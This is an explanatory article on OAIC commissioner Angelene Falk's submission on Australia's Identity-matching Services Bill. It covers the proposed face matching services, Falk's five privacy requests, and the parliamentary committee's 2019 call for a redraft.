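# Angelene Falk's OAIC submission on Australia's Identity-matching Services Bill 2019

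## What would the bill have set up, and how did Falk's submission come before the committee?

The Identity-matching Services Bill (IMS Bill) would have let Australia's Department of Home Affairs run a national system for matching faces against passport, visa and driver licence photos. The government introduced it in February 2018 and again in July 2019, but neither version became law. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, which draws members from both houses and reviews national security legislation, examined the bill both times and recommended a redraft in October 2019. Angelene Falk, then acting head of the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national regulator of privacy and freedom of information, made a submission to the committee. Falk supported the aim of fighting identity crime but wanted stronger privacy safeguards in the bill itself.

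The bill grew out of the Intergovernmental Agreement on Identity Matching Services, which federal, state and territory leaders signed on 5 October 2017 at a special meeting on counter-terrorism. Under the agreement, they would share and match identity information across state borders. Petrie (2019) explained in *Identity-matching Services Bill 2019 and Australian Passports Amendment (Identity-matching Services) Bill 2019*, a briefing for members of parliament, that the agreement gave no agency the legal power to share anything. That power had to come from the laws of each state and territory. Queensland legislated in March 2018 and New South Wales in November 2018. The Australian Capital Territory signed up only in part, agreeing to release its data for certain purposes but staying out of one of the licence-checking services.

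The IMS Bill was the federal part of this arrangement. It would have authorised Home Affairs to operate the matching services, but a police force or passport office would still have needed authority under some other law to collect and disclose information through them. A companion bill, the Passports Bill, would have let the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade disclose passport data to the services. It would also have let computer programs make decisions under passport law, including decisions to disclose data.

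### The hub, the licence database and the services

Home Affairs would have run two facilities. One was the interoperability hub, which carries requests and answers between agencies. The hub stores no identity records and does no face matching, and Peter Dutton, the home affairs minister in 2018, compared it to a router. At first, users would log in to a web page and type in each request. Later, agencies could connect their own systems directly.

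The other facility, the National Driver Licence Facial Recognition Solution, would have been a driver licence database in which each state and territory road agency had its own partition, with its own access controls. The Commonwealth would have managed the matching software and a central store of face templates, which are digital maps of the positions of people's facial features. Software can compare templates much faster than a person can compare photos. Under the Intergovernmental Agreement, the Commonwealth could not view or change the records in a state's partition, but Petrie points out that the bill contained no express limit of that kind.

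Five services would have run through these facilities:

- The Face Verification Service (FVS) checks whether a person is who they claim to be, by comparing their details with one particular government document. This is one-to-one matching.
- The Face Identification Service (FIS) searches a collection of photos to find out who an unknown person is, or whether someone holds several identities. This is one-to-many matching.
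- The One Person One Licence Service looks for people who hold licences under more than one name or in more than one state.
- The Facial Recognition Analysis Utility Service lets a road agency run face matching on its own records, to check their quality.
- The identity data sharing service covers other exchanges of identity information between government authorities through the hub.

The minister could have added further services by making rules, which either house of Parliament could disallow.

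Private companies and local councils could have used the FVS if they had the person's consent, reasonably needed to verify the person's identity, had a presence in Australia, and were bound by the Privacy Act or comparable privacy obligations. The FIS would have been limited to listed agencies, including state and federal police, the domestic intelligence agency ASIO, the Australian Border Force, anti-corruption bodies and the departments that handle migration, citizenship and passports. These agencies could have used it only to combat identity fraud or for law enforcement, national security, protective security or community safety, and not for road safety or routine identity checks.

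### One request of each kind

Suppose a passport officer wants to check the claimed identity of an applicant who recently became a citizen. The officer enters the applicant's name and date of birth in the hub and attaches the photo from the application. The hub passes the request to the database that holds citizenship photos. Software there finds that one person's record, compares the two faces and sends a result back through the hub. If the faces don't match, the officer investigates further. The bill also allowed for a version that returns the stored photo for the officer to look at.

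Suppose a detective has a still from a security camera but no name, and sends the still through the hub to, say, the driver licence database. The software turns the face into a template and compares it with the templates of all the licence holders there. The detective gets back the photos and details of the people who look most like the person in the still, and has to work out which of them, if any, is that person. Petrie calls the FIS one of the more controversial parts of the scheme because a search can expose the personal information of several people who have no connection to the person in the original image.

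The risk of a wrong match grows with the size of the collection. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. An FVS check makes one comparison, so an impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. An FIS search of 10 million photos makes 10 million comparisons, so it would return ten wrong people on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is above 99.99 per cent. The detective may therefore receive ten wrong faces, plus the right one if the person in the still has a licence.

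An operator can set the software to require a closer resemblance, which reduces false matches but also makes it miss more correct ones. A false match in the FVS lets an impostor through, while one in the FIS can bring an uninvolved person to the attention of police.

### The government's case

The government's main argument for the bill was identity crime. David Coleman, the immigration minister, told Parliament in 2019 that one in four Australians would fall victim to it at some point and that its direct cost exceeded $2 billion a year. The Australian Institute of Criminology and the Australian Bureau of Statistics put the cost for 2015–16 at $2.65 billion, including indirect losses. In the institute's 2017 survey, 13.1 per cent of respondents reported misuse of their personal information in the previous twelve months, up from 8.5 per cent a year earlier. These figures show that the problem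 is large, but they do not measure how much of it face matching would prevent.

The more specific argument was that the existing Document Verification Service could not detect a substituted photo. Since 2009 government agencies had been able to use it to check whether the details on an identity document matched the issuer's records. This caught made-up names, but according to the government's explanatory memorandum, criminals had responded by stealing real identities and putting their own photos on copies of genuine documents. Detecting these forgeries requires checking the face, which the FVS does. This seems a good argument for one-to-one matching, and for some one-to-many matching, since a person who has obtained several licences under stolen names will show up only in a search across many records.

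Speed was another reason for the bill. Police could already ask another agency to identify a photo, but staff often had to process the request by hand, and an answer could take several days or longer. The government also linked identity crime to terrorism and organised crime, and Coleman said that people with terrorism convictions had used fake identities to buy ammunition and chemicals. Petrie found little public data on the link with organised crime, although Australian and European police agencies had asserted it for years.

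One-to-one matching through the FVS began before the bill, in November 2016, when the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade and the Australian Federal Police gained access to citizenship photos held by the immigration department. The bill would have given Home Affairs an express legal basis to run the whole system, including the licence database. It would also have made it easier for states to supply licence photos. Some state laws forbid road agencies to disclose licence data unless a Commonwealth law authorises it. The bill would have provided that authorisation, so fewer states would have had to amend their own legislation.

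Queensland police had planned to search about 46 million images during the 2018 Commonwealth Games on the Gold Coast. In a later evaluation, which Petrie quotes from press reports, they wrote that state and federal legislation had not passed in time and that they had about eight million images instead. The ABC, the national broadcaster, reported that the system identified none of its 16 high-priority targets. A larger collection might have contained more of them. At the invented error rate used above, it would also have returned about 46 wrong images per search, compared with about eight for the smaller collection.

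### The regulator and its agreement with the government

The OAIC is an independent statutory agency. Under section 28A of the Privacy Act 1988, the commissioner's functions include examining proposed laws that would authorise what might otherwise be an interference with privacy, or that might harm privacy in some other way, and ensuring that any such harm is minimised. Falk cited both functions in the submission, the OAIC's *Review of the Identity-matching Services Bill 2018* (2018), before making five requests, the first of which was to put the main privacy protections in the bill. The commissioner's role is advisory, so neither the government nor the committee had to accept Falk's proposals.

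Under a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2017) with the Attorney-General's Department, which then ran the project, the OAIC also agreed to carry out two privacy assessments of the scheme for a total of $150,000. One would look at the hub, with a report due by 1 October 2018, and the other at the driver licence database, with a report due a year later. Both would concentrate on two of the Privacy Act's rules for handling personal information, the Australian Privacy Principles on open and transparent management and on security. For the hub, the assessors were to check, among other things, whether it kept more data about searches than it needed, whether users had only the access their agencies had agreed to, and whether there had been breaches or complaints. Timothy Pilgrim, then privacy commissioner, signed the memorandum on 15 November 2017. Home Affairs took over the project, and the department's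 side of the agreement, on 20 December.

When Falk wrote to the committee, the OAIC had a paid agreement with the department whose bill it was criticising, which raises a fair question about whether the advice was compromised. The agreement left the commissioner's legal powers intact and let the office decline any task that created a conflict of interest, though the department could nominate priorities for the work. The payments were also small, at $75,000 a year, or about 0.3 per cent of the office's annual revenue. The OAIC's *Commissioner brief* (2020), notes prepared for a Senate hearing, lists total revenue of $23.234 million for 2019–20.

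Falk's advice in 2018 could not have drawn on an assessment under this agreement. The first payment was not due until June 2018, after the submission. The OAIC's *Variation to extend term of Memorandum of Understanding* (2020), which Falk signed in June 2020, postponed the start of the assessments and the payments by another year because the 2019 bill had still not passed. The reports were then due in October 2021 and October 2022.

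According to the OAIC's *Annual Report 2019–20* (2020), Falk had held senior positions at the office since 2012 and had been deputy commissioner from 2016. Falk became acting Australian Information Commissioner and acting Privacy Commissioner on 24 March 2018, seventeen days before the date on the submission. Falk's appointment to both posts became permanent on 16 August 2018.

### A 2018 submission in a 2019 review

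The government introduced the first IMS Bill and the first Passports Bill on 7 February 2018. Falk's submission on both bills is dated 10 April 2018 and addressed to the committee's chair, Andrew Hastie. The committee received 20 submissions and held two public hearings, but the House of Representatives never debated the bills. The bills and the committee's review lapsed on 11 April 2019, when the House was dissolved for an election.

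On 31 July 2019 the government reintroduced both bills with the same wording. It had not added changes that the minister had promised to another parliamentary committee, such as a duty to give reasons when new rules departed from the information commissioner's advice. Falk's comments on particular clauses therefore still applied. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (2019) opened a new review, accepted all the submissions and transcripts from the first as evidence, and invited further submissions by 6 September.

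There is no sign that the OAIC made a new or supplementary submission on the 2019 bill. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security's *Submissions* (2019) lists supplementary submissions from bodies that had written in 2018 and had more to add, such as the Law Council of Australia and the Australian Human Rights Commission, under their old numbers. Seven of these come first in the list, and neither they nor the first 13 new submissions include one from the OAIC. The OAIC counted 22 submissions on all subjects in its annual report for 2019–20, and none of the eight it describes individually is on this bill.

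The OAIC's later notes are better evidence. Its October 2020 brief on biometrics discusses the 2019 bill but mentions only a submission made to the committee in 2018. The same set of notes lists five dated submissions on an encryption law, so the staff who prepared it kept track of repeat submissions. A later OAIC *Commissioner brief* on biometrics also cites only the 2018 submission. References to Falk's submission on the 2019 bill therefore almost certainly refer to the letter of 10 April 2018.

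The committee seems to have used Falk's submission. In *Parliamentary Speech*, Hastie (2019) presented the committee's report on 24 October and illustrated the support for the bill's aims by quoting an unnamed submitter who welcomed measures to "enable law enforcement bodies to cooperate to achieve this objective". Falk's letter contains the same words.

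## What safeguards did Falk ask for, and why?

Falk supported the bill's aim but criticised its drafting. Falk wrote that privacy is not an absolute right and sometimes has to give way to a compelling public benefit, but that a law letting organisations collect, use or disclose personal information should be reasonable, necessary and proportionate to its objectives. Falk wanted the bills worded as narrowly as their objectives allowed, because they would affect the vast majority of people living in Australia and speed up the movement of their information. Falk did not claim that face matching itself was unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate. The Australian Human Rights Commission went further than Falk and recommended that the bills not pass in their current form.

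All five of Falk's requests concern the IMS Bill. She asked for no change to the Passports Bill, not even to its provision for decisions by computer.

### The exception for uses authorised by law

Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that collects personal information for one purpose generally cannot use or disclose it for another. Exceptions include when the person consents and when an Australian law requires or authorises the new use. Face templates, and photos that agencies use for automated matching, count as sensitive information, which has stronger protection. The exception for uses authorised by law still applies to sensitive information.

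Suppose a woman gives the passport office a photo for her passport. Later, a detective wants to compare a still from a robbery with the passport photos. She supplied her photo for a different purpose and nobody has asked for her consent, so the passport office needs an exception under the Privacy Act before it can make the photo available for the search. The two bills would have provided one. The Passports Bill would have authorised the foreign affairs department to disclose her photo to a matching service, and the IMS Bill would have authorised Home Affairs to collect it, use it and pass it on. Software could then have compared her face with the robber's without her knowing, and this would have complied with the Act.

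Passport law already allowed some disclosures of this kind, including for law enforcement, and Petrie doubted the Passports Bill would extend them much. Automation would have been the bigger change, because it would have let agencies search far more photos far more often.

The foreign affairs department would still have had to keep the woman's photo secure, take care that its records were accurate and be open about how it managed them. If someone stole the photo and the theft was likely to cause her serious harm, the department would have had to tell her and the OAIC under the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme, which began in February 2018. But none of these privacy duties restricts who may search for a face, or why. Once a law authorises a use, such restrictions have to come from the law itself or from something else that binds the users. This is why so much of Falk's letter is about which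 safeguards were in the bill and which were elsewhere.

### Privacy protections in the Act itself

Falk's first and broadest request was that the bill should be the main source of privacy protection, with agreements and policies supporting it.

Clause 21 of the bill already made it an offence, with a maximum of two years in prison, for an "entrusted person" to record or disclose protected information without legal authority. Falk welcomed this. But entrusted persons were Home Affairs staff, people on loan to the department and its contractors. A police officer who misused a search result would not have committed the offence, though other laws might have applied.

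Most of the other protections were in documents outside the Bill. The Intergovernmental Agreement commits its parties to "robust privacy and security safeguards", including privacy impact assessments, annual compliance audits and staff training. Participation agreements and data-sharing arrangements would have set conditions on how each body could use another's data. When Falk wrote, these documents were still out for consultation and could have changed. An Act can be changed only by a vote of both houses of Parliament, after public scrutiny. Falk wanted the safeguards to have the same protection because the services would handle so much sensitive information.

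One of Falk's examples was a limit on which offences police could use the services to investigate, but the submission misstates it. Falk wrote that the agreement intended to restrict police to offences with a *minimum* penalty of three years' imprisonment. The agreement's wording, quoted in The Strategist's *Time for an about-face*, is "a maximum penalty of not less than three years imprisonment". An offence punishable by anything from a fine to five years in prison would meet the agreement's test but not the one in the submission. Most Australian offences have a maximum penalty and no minimum, so Falk's version would have ruled out nearly all police searches.

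Falk also made the threshold sound wider than it was. It applied only to the FIS, the search used to identify an unknown person, and only when agencies in different jurisdictions shared data. Police searching their own state's licence photos would not have had to meet it. Neither mistake weakens Falk's argument, because the bill contained no threshold at all.

The government acknowledged this in its explanatory memorandum, without giving a reason. It intended the three-year limit to apply as a matter of policy. Any change to the agreement would need the consent of the states and territories, and each would have to agree before anyone could use its data to investigate additional offences. This was a safeguard for licence photos, but it left the decision to governments, with no role for Parliament.

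There was also some reason to expect pressure to amend the agreement. It provided for a review, twelve months after the FIS began, of whether the definition of law enforcement made the service as useful as possible to police while keeping appropriate privacy safeguards. Petrie thought the government had left the threshold out of the bill to allow a wider list of offences later. Petrie considered it unlikely but theoretically possible that, without an amendment to the agreement, police could use the FIS to identify someone suspected of a minor infringement.

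The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills, which checks bills for their effect on personal rights, had raised the same problem on 14 February 2018, a week after the government introduced the bill. It warned that agencies might match the faces of people suspected of offences as minor as jaywalking. It asked Peter Dutton, the home affairs minister, whether the bill could make the safeguards legal requirements, or at least require agencies to adopt them before getting access. Falk cited the committee's report in her submission.

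Dutton replied on 4 April, six days before the date on Falk's letter. He wrote that the bill and the agreement already gave strong protection, and that the bill was only one part of a broad system of controls. He described the arrangement the committee had questioned but did not explain why the safeguards could not go in the Act. The best explanation is probably flexibility, since the scheme depended on eight state and territory governments and amending an Act is slow. The committee repeated its concerns on 9 May.

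The committee and the minister, Peter Dutton, also disagreed about the disclosure offence. Because the bill treated legal authority as an exception to the offence, an accused person would have had to produce some evidence of that authority. The committee suggested making the lack of authority part of the offence, which the prosecution would then have to prove. Dutton answered that prosecutors would find it extremely difficult to show that no law authorised a disclosure, whereas the person who made the disclosure should know which law they were relying on.

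### Councils and private bodies

Second, Falk asked for a clause limiting local councils and private bodies to the FVS, the one-to-one check of a claimed identity. The government had described this limit in the explanatory memorandum, but Falk could not find it in the bill.

Petrie read the bill as already containing the restriction Falk wanted. Councils and private bodies could use only one of the bill's five services, the Face Verification Service (FVS). The bill listed the agencies that could use the Face Identification Service (FIS), and the list included no companies or councils. It also limited the identity data sharing service to Commonwealth, state and territory authorities. On this reading, a bank could not have searched for an unknown face even without Falk's clause.

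The two readings are compatible because the list of services was open-ended. Under clause 7(1)(f), the minister could create new services by making rules, as long as the services used identification information and ran through the hub or the licence database. A new service could be open to councils and private bodies if its purpose was to verify identity and they met conditions such as obtaining consent.

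The minister could have made rules that let banks, for example, check their customers' voices against a government collection of recordings. The minister could have used clause 5(1)(n) to make voice recordings a type of identification information, and then clause 7(1)(f) to create the voice-checking service. The minister would have had to consult the information and human rights commissioners, and either house of parliament could have disallowed the rules, but they would have taken effect without a vote in their favour. Any service for private bodies had to be for verification, so the minister does not seem to have had the power to let companies search for strangers.

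In 2018, Andrew Rice, the Home Affairs official responsible for identity and biometrics, told the committee that the department had drafted the provisions on private access "to allow for future use", according to Biometric Update's *Australian government official tells parliamentary inquiry changes future-proof biometric legislation*. He said the department had left room for other biometrics for the same reason, although it had no plans to add any. State ministers would still have to agree to private access.

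The agreement required a state's minister to expressly approve private use of that state's data. It also required a privacy impact assessment, an access policy and a program of audits. But these conditions covered only information held by the states and territories, so they would not have protected passport or visa photos, which the Commonwealth holds.

Under Falk's clause, the government would have had to take an amending bill to Parliament before giving a company anything beyond the FVS. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted to remove both rule-making powers.

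### The annual report

Clause 28 required the head of Home Affairs to give the minister an annual report for tabling in Parliament. The report would list how many requests each government authority except ASIO had made for the FVS, the FIS and the One Person One Licence Service, and how many of those requests had produced information or confirmed an identity. For the FIS, it would also show the kind of activity behind the requests. It would give only combined totals for private bodies.

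These figures would have shown how heavily agencies used the services but revealed little about how well the services worked. Falk wanted the report to also cover data breaches, security incidents and accuracy problems, and suggested including system outages and the number of matches that identified the wrong person. This would make the effects on privacy more visible and help the minister find faults to fix.

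If a police force had made 1,000 FIS searches in a year and 900 had returned photos, the report would have included both numbers. Readers could not have told from them whether police found the right person 800 times or 80, or how many uninvolved people police questioned in the process.

False matches would have been harder to count than breaches or outages, because often only the investigating officer would learn which people in a search result were the wrong ones. Home Affairs would have needed agencies to report what happened after each search. Falk's letter does not cover this.

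Organisations already had to notify the OAIC of serious breaches, but that scheme did not require a report to Parliament and did not cover some of the bodies that would use the services, particularly state agencies. Clause 28 would have let the minister demand extra information for the annual report, but would not have obliged the minister to do so.

Falk noticed two further omissions from what the annual report had to cover, both of which the Scrutiny of Bills Committee had also found. Clause 23 allowed Home Affairs staff to disclose protected information to prevent a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or health, and clause 24 allowed them to disclose it to the Integrity Commissioner in a corruption matter. Falk asked for the report to cover both kinds of disclosure, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality.

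Dutton agreed to report the life and health disclosures and undertook to propose an amendment. He refused to report the corruption disclosures, saying that this could compromise their confidentiality, that the head of the department might not know about them, and that the Integrity Commissioner already had separate reporting duties. This seems a reasonable answer, particularly for a disclosure about corruption inside Home Affairs. The committee accepted his explanation and asked the government to add it to the explanatory memorandum.

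### The five-year review

Clause 29 required the minister to start a review of the Act and the matching services within five years of the Act's commencement. Falk thought five years was disproportionately long for a law about such sensitive information. If the bill had become law at the end of 2019, the review could have begun as late as the end of 2024, with a report some time after that.

Falk asked the committee to consider whether five years was an appropriate period for the bill's review, but did not propose a different one. Falk compared the bill with the 2015 data retention law, which made telecommunications companies keep records about their customers' communications. Like the bill, that law introduced new ways of handling large volumes of personal information, but it required a review within three and a half years. Falk supported tabling the review in Parliament, which the bill already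 required, and encouraged the government to publish as much of it as possible.

Falk did not use a closer comparison, the Intergovernmental Agreement, which provided for a general review three years after it commenced. That review would cover the effectiveness of the services, their impact on privacy and how well the safeguards worked, and the Commonwealth would publish the results online. Petrie could not tell whether the government meant the review in the bill to be separate from this one.

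The government said it chose five years because some states and territories would take a while to join, and a review needed enough experience from all of them. This reason has some merit. The agreement's three years ran from its commencement, so if it commenced when it was signed in October 2017, they would have ended in October 2020. Even if Parliament had passed the 2019 bill promptly, a reviewer would have had about a year of the full scheme to examine. But problems with security or false matches could appear well before the last state joined. Two reviews would address both concerns, and section 43 of the law Parliament passed in 2023 provides for an interim review and a fuller one (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023).

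### Consultation on the minister's rules

The bill required the minister to consult the information commissioner before adding a new type of identification information or a new matching service. Falk welcomed this and asked for the same duty to apply to every rule made under the Act.

Clause 30 gave the minister a wide power to make rules, including any that were "necessary or convenient" for carrying out the Act. These rules could not create offences, impose taxes, grant powers of arrest or search, or change the text of the Act. Falk was concerned that rules within these limits could still have large effects, given the amount and sensitivity of the information. For example, the minister could add an agency to the list of FIS users if that agency had taken over a function from a state or territory agency already on it. The duty to consult does not seem to have covered such a rule, although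 it would determine who could search for unknown faces.

Even after consulting the commissioner, the minister could have ignored the advice. To address this, the Scrutiny of Bills Committee suggested that a rule should be invalid if the minister had not consulted. It also recommended that the minister be required to consider the commissioners' submissions and give reasons for departing from their advice. Dutton accepted the duty to consider submissions and give reasons, and promised to propose an amendment. Falk had asked for consultation on all rules, but the amendment would have strengthened it only where the bill already required it.

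### The missing amendments

Dutton had promised two changes in April 2018, one to the annual report and one to the consultation process. When the first bill lapsed a year later, the government had circulated no amendments to it, according to the bill's official web page, the Parliament of Australia's *Identity-matching Services Bill 2018* (2018). This may mean little, since the House had no occasion to amend a bill it had never debated.

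The government could easily have included both changes when it reintroduced the bill, but Petrie found neither in the new text. The new explanatory memorandum also lacked the explanations the committee had requested about the disclosure offence and corruption disclosures. Nothing else in the bill had changed either, despite about seventeen months of criticism, including Falk's. The government therefore probably reused the old text without revising it, rather than deciding against these changes in particular.

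The Scrutiny of Bills Committee considered the reintroduced bill in its fifth digest of 2019, which the Parliament of Australia's *Scrutiny Digest 2019* (2019) dates to 11 September. The Parliament of Australia's *Index of Bills Considered by the Committee* (2019) lists the bill as "advice only" rather than "response required", so the committee did not require the minister to explain what had happened to the amendments.

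## Why did the committee reject the bill as drafted, and how far did it follow Falk?

The committee rejected the IMS Bill because its text left out too much of the scheme. In its advisory report of 24 October 2019, the committee argued that citizens should be able to read a law and learn what it authorises and their rights and responsibilities under it, and that this was especially important for a bill that could affect most Australians. The committee supported the bill's aims but thought it needed "a significant amount of re-drafting and not simple amending", according to InnovationAus, a technology news site.

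iTnews' *Govt told to rewrite facial recognition bills* quotes the committee's complaint that the design of the services was largely "left to Access and Participation Agreements or the practices of data holding agencies". Suppose a driver in Melbourne wanted to know whether Sydney police could search for her face over a minor offence. From the bill, she would have learned that police could use the FIS to investigate any offence. To find the three-year threshold, she would have had to read the Intergovernmental Agreement. Any further conditions on the use of Victorian photos would have been in a participation agreement or a data-sharing arrangement.

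Like the committee, Falk wanted more in the Act, but her reason was that governments could change an agreement without going through Parliament. The committee was concerned that people could not tell from the bill what the scheme allowed, which is a reason to spell out the powers as well as the protections.

The committee recommended that the government redraft the bill according to four principles, which Hastie read to the House:

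- The scheme should be built around privacy and transparency, with robust safeguards.
- It should be subject to parliamentary oversight, and its functions should be reasonable, proportionate and transparent.
- There should be annual reporting on the use of the services.
- The Act should require a participation agreement that sets out the obligations of all parties in detail.

iTnews called the first of these rather vague, and a drafter could indeed have satisfied it in many ways. The third added little, since clause 28 already required an annual report. The fourth was the most concrete. The bill did not mention participation agreements, so an Act that required one would have been a real change, although the parties could still have settled much of its content themselves. The committee also asked to review the redrafted bill, which would have let it check what Home Affairs had made of the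 principles.

The committee made a more precise recommendation on the Passports Bill. The government had said it would automate only low-risk passport decisions, but the bill contained no such limit. The committee wanted computers to make only decisions that were favourable or neutral for the person, which would not harm their legal rights or give them a reason to seek review. A computer could then have approved a passport renewal but not refused one.

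It is less clear how this test would have applied to the automatic release of passport photos for matching, one of the government's main reasons for the provision. Releasing a photo changes nobody's legal rights, but it can lead to an arrest. Falk had not asked for any change to the Passports Bill, but the committee went further and recommended that it not proceed until the committee had reviewed the new IMS Bill.

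### An advisory report from a government-led committee

The committee had no power to block the legislation, although InDaily's *Facial recognition push "nothing to do with mass surveillance"* (2019) reported that it had been "blocked". The government could have asked Parliament to pass the bill unchanged. Dutton said the next day that he would keep pursuing the laws and that his department would resolve the committee's problems with them. Another government spokesperson promised to work with the committee.

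The report still put the government in a difficult position, because its own members had agreed to it. The Conversation's *Why the government's proposed facial recognition database is causing such alarm* describes the committee as government-controlled. In *PJCIS Report*, a speech to the House, Labor's shadow attorney-general Dreyfus (2019) thanked six Liberal members, including the chair, Hastie, for supporting the recommendations. According to InnovationAus, this was the first time in nearly two decades that the committee had sent government legislation back for a complete redraft.

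### Warrants and the three-year threshold

The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted agencies to obtain a warrant before using the FIS, a requirement Falk had not requested. The Commission argued in its *Review of the Identity-matching Services Bill 2018 and the Australian Passports Amendment* (2018) that the uninvolved people whose details each search returned could become suspects and, in practice, have to prove their innocence.

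Home Affairs rejected a warrant requirement in a written submission. Identity Week's *Australian govt rejects warrant for face matching system* quotes its argument that preparing and hearing applications would delay investigations, undermine some of them and divert resources. The department thought the requirement would "effectively prevent government agencies from using the services" in many cases. It also pointed out that police do not usually need a warrant to get identifying information, Biometric Update reported.

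This last point seems to be the department's best. Police did not need a warrant to have another agency identify a photo by hand, so the commission was asking for a stricter rule for identification by computer. But the labour of manual requests limited how many police could make. A warrant requirement would have replaced that limit, which the bill would have removed.

The argument about delay is strong for emergencies such as a kidnapping, but Parliament could have exempted those. Home Affairs said it was unclear how often agencies would use the FIS. Without an estimate, it is hard to judge the claim that warrants would have prevented its use in many cases.

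The commission wanted several other limits that Falk had not raised. Agencies would have to delete the information they received once they had established or verified a person's identity, and could not use it for anything else. The commission also wanted to remove road safety and routine identity checks from the purposes for which agencies could share information.

Falk and others wanted the three-year threshold in the Act. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, told a committee hearing in May 2018 that without the threshold, agencies could use face matching to prosecute jaywalking and littering. According to Biometric Update's *Proposed Australian facial recognition system faces criticism over mission creep, vague limitations*, Andrew Rice of Home Affairs replied that the threshold would have excluded some serious offences, including some related to child exploitation.

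Rice's answer gave a reason missing from the explanatory memorandum, but it is hard to reconcile with the government's promise there to apply the threshold as policy. If the threshold stopped police from investigating child exploitation, it would do so whether it was in a policy or an Act. Rice had given a reason to adjust the threshold rather than omit it, and the government could have adjusted it by listing exceptions in the bill.

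The committee did not recommend a warrant requirement or an offence threshold. Its second principle, that the scheme's functions should be proportionate, could support either one, but Home Affairs could also have argued that its existing policies met that principle.

### Surveillance, protests and outright opposition

Many submitters feared that agencies would link the FIS to security cameras and identify people as they went about their business. In his speech, Dreyfus quoted the Human Rights Commission's warning that the bill seemed to contemplate surveillance of the whole community before any crime had happened. Dreyfus did not believe the government was planning this, but he argued that if it had no such intention, it should not object to a law prohibiting mass surveillance.

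Biometric Update reports that a Home Affairs official told the committee in 2018 that the system was "not intended for mass surveillance" and could not run on live public feeds. If so, it could not at that time have tracked people in real time. Petrie records that Queensland's information commissioner nevertheless thought the minister's power to add services might be broad enough to allow blanket surveillance, and recommended that the bill expressly exclude it. An express exclusion would have applied even if Home Affairs had later upgraded the system to use live feeds.

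Dreyfus was also concerned that the bill would let authorities use face matching to identify people in a crowd at a lawful protest. Earlier that month, Dutton had called for protesters to face mandatory prison sentences and lose their welfare payments, and for people to photograph and publicly shame them.

The bill allowed the FIS to be used to prevent or detect any offence, so police could have searched for faces in a crowd if they expected someone to block a road, even though attending a lawful protest was not itself a ground for using the service. The bill also excluded political opinions from the information that the services could share. This would have given protesters little protection, because the exclusion did not cover information from which someone could infer a person's opinions, and a photo taken at a rally could still have led police to a name and address.

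Some groups opposed the scheme itself, regardless of how the government drafted the bill. When leaders signed the Intergovernmental Agreement in October 2017, the Australian Privacy Foundation, Digital Rights Watch and several civil liberties councils called a national face database "fundamentally incompatible with a free and open society". Electronic Frontiers Australia (2019) welcomed the committee's report and compared the proposed system to the Chinese government's surveillance in Xinjiang and Hong Kong.

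The Human Rights Law Centre, a legal advocacy group, had a more mixed position. In its *Submission to PJCIS Identity Matching Services*, on the 2018 bill, it welcomed the idea of a legal framework for using and sharing facial images. In September 2019 it urged Parliament to reject the scheme. Its *Parliament should reject the Morrison Government's facial recognition scheme* quotes Emily Howie, one of its legal directors, who said the law would give Home Affairs "virtual carte blanche" over sensitive personal data. These positions are consistent, since the centre could want a law on face matching but oppose this one.

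Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory, which had both signed the agreement, also criticised the bill. They said it went beyond what they had agreed to. The federal government had more reason to listen to them than to the civil liberties groups, because it needed the states and territories to supply their licence photos.

Hastie said the committee fully supported the bills' objectives, and it did not accept the case against face matching itself. Its position was close to Falk's.

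### Falk's five requests and the recommendations

The committee clearly adopted one of Falk's requests and dealt with another in general terms. Its recommendations did not take up the other three.

| Falk's request | Closest recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the bill the main source of privacy protection | Redraft the bill with robust safeguards and require a participation agreement | Adopted, without a list of safeguards |
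| Limit councils and private bodies to the FVS | None | Not taken up |
| Report data breaches, security incidents and false matches each year | Report annually on the use of the services | Adopted in general terms at most |
| Reconsider the five-year wait for a review | None | Not taken up |
| Consult the information commissioner on all rules | None | Not taken up |

On the first request, Hastie told the House that the legislation should clearly explain the safeguards and oversight mechanisms. He acknowledged that the explanatory memorandum described some of them but said the bill did not set them out adequately. Falk had made the same criticism and had also named particular measures, such as annual audits and the offence threshold. The committee let the government decide which of these to include.

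It is harder to say whether the committee followed Falk's third request, that the report cover failures. The committee asked only for reporting on "use", which could mean little more than the numbers of searches that the bill already required. The government could have read the recommendation broadly enough to include failures, but the wording did not require this.

Falk had asked for a review of the system once it was running, but the committee asked for a further review so that it could examine the new bill before Parliament passed it.

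Falk's last request was that the minister get expert advice before making rules. The general principle of parliamentary oversight did not cover this, since Parliament could already disallow the rules once they were made. In a joint submission, Liberty Victoria's *Review of the Identity-matching Services Bill 2018 and the Australian Passports Amendment*, civil liberties councils called the OAIC underfunded and doubted that the minister would accept the commissioners' advice.

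The committee may have passed over details such as the review date and the reporting clause because it was asking the government for a new bill, so there was little point in correcting the old one. It did not necessarily disagree with the requests it left out of its recommendations.

### Did Falk influence the recommendations?

The committee agreed with Falk on the main point, but this is weak evidence that she persuaded it, because others had made the same point before her, including the Scrutiny of Bills Committee, whose report she cited. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (2018) sent its submission on 21 March, twenty days before the date on Falk's letter, and warned that agreements might not be enforceable and that governments could change basic controls without parliamentary oversight. Queensland's information commissioner wrote on the same day and argued, according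 to Petrie, that the bill did not put the core of the governments' agreement into law.

Some of Falk's narrower requests also overlapped with other submissions. Both state commissioners wanted reporting on data breaches or misuse. Falk asked for the five-year review period to be reconsidered, while Queensland's commissioner more specifically preferred a review two years after the law began. The Law Council wanted the minister to publish the results of consultations on new rules and explain any departure from the commissioners' advice. Falk's request was broader in one respect, because she wanted consultation on every rule. The committee recommended neither her change nor the Law Council's.

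In *Report on identity-matching strikes the right balance* (2019), a statement issued on the day of the committee's report, the Law Council of Australia also claimed that the report reflected its own recommendations. The committee had received 40 submissions over its two reviews, and several could have supported the same conclusion.

The best sign that the committee used Falk's letter is a sentence Hastie quoted from an unnamed submitter. It matches Falk's except for a comma and the tense of one verb, which is "aim" in Falk's letter and "aimed" in Hastie's quotation. Two people are unlikely to have written such similar sentences independently, so Hastie was very likely quoting Falk, although another submitter could have copied the sentence from the OAIC.

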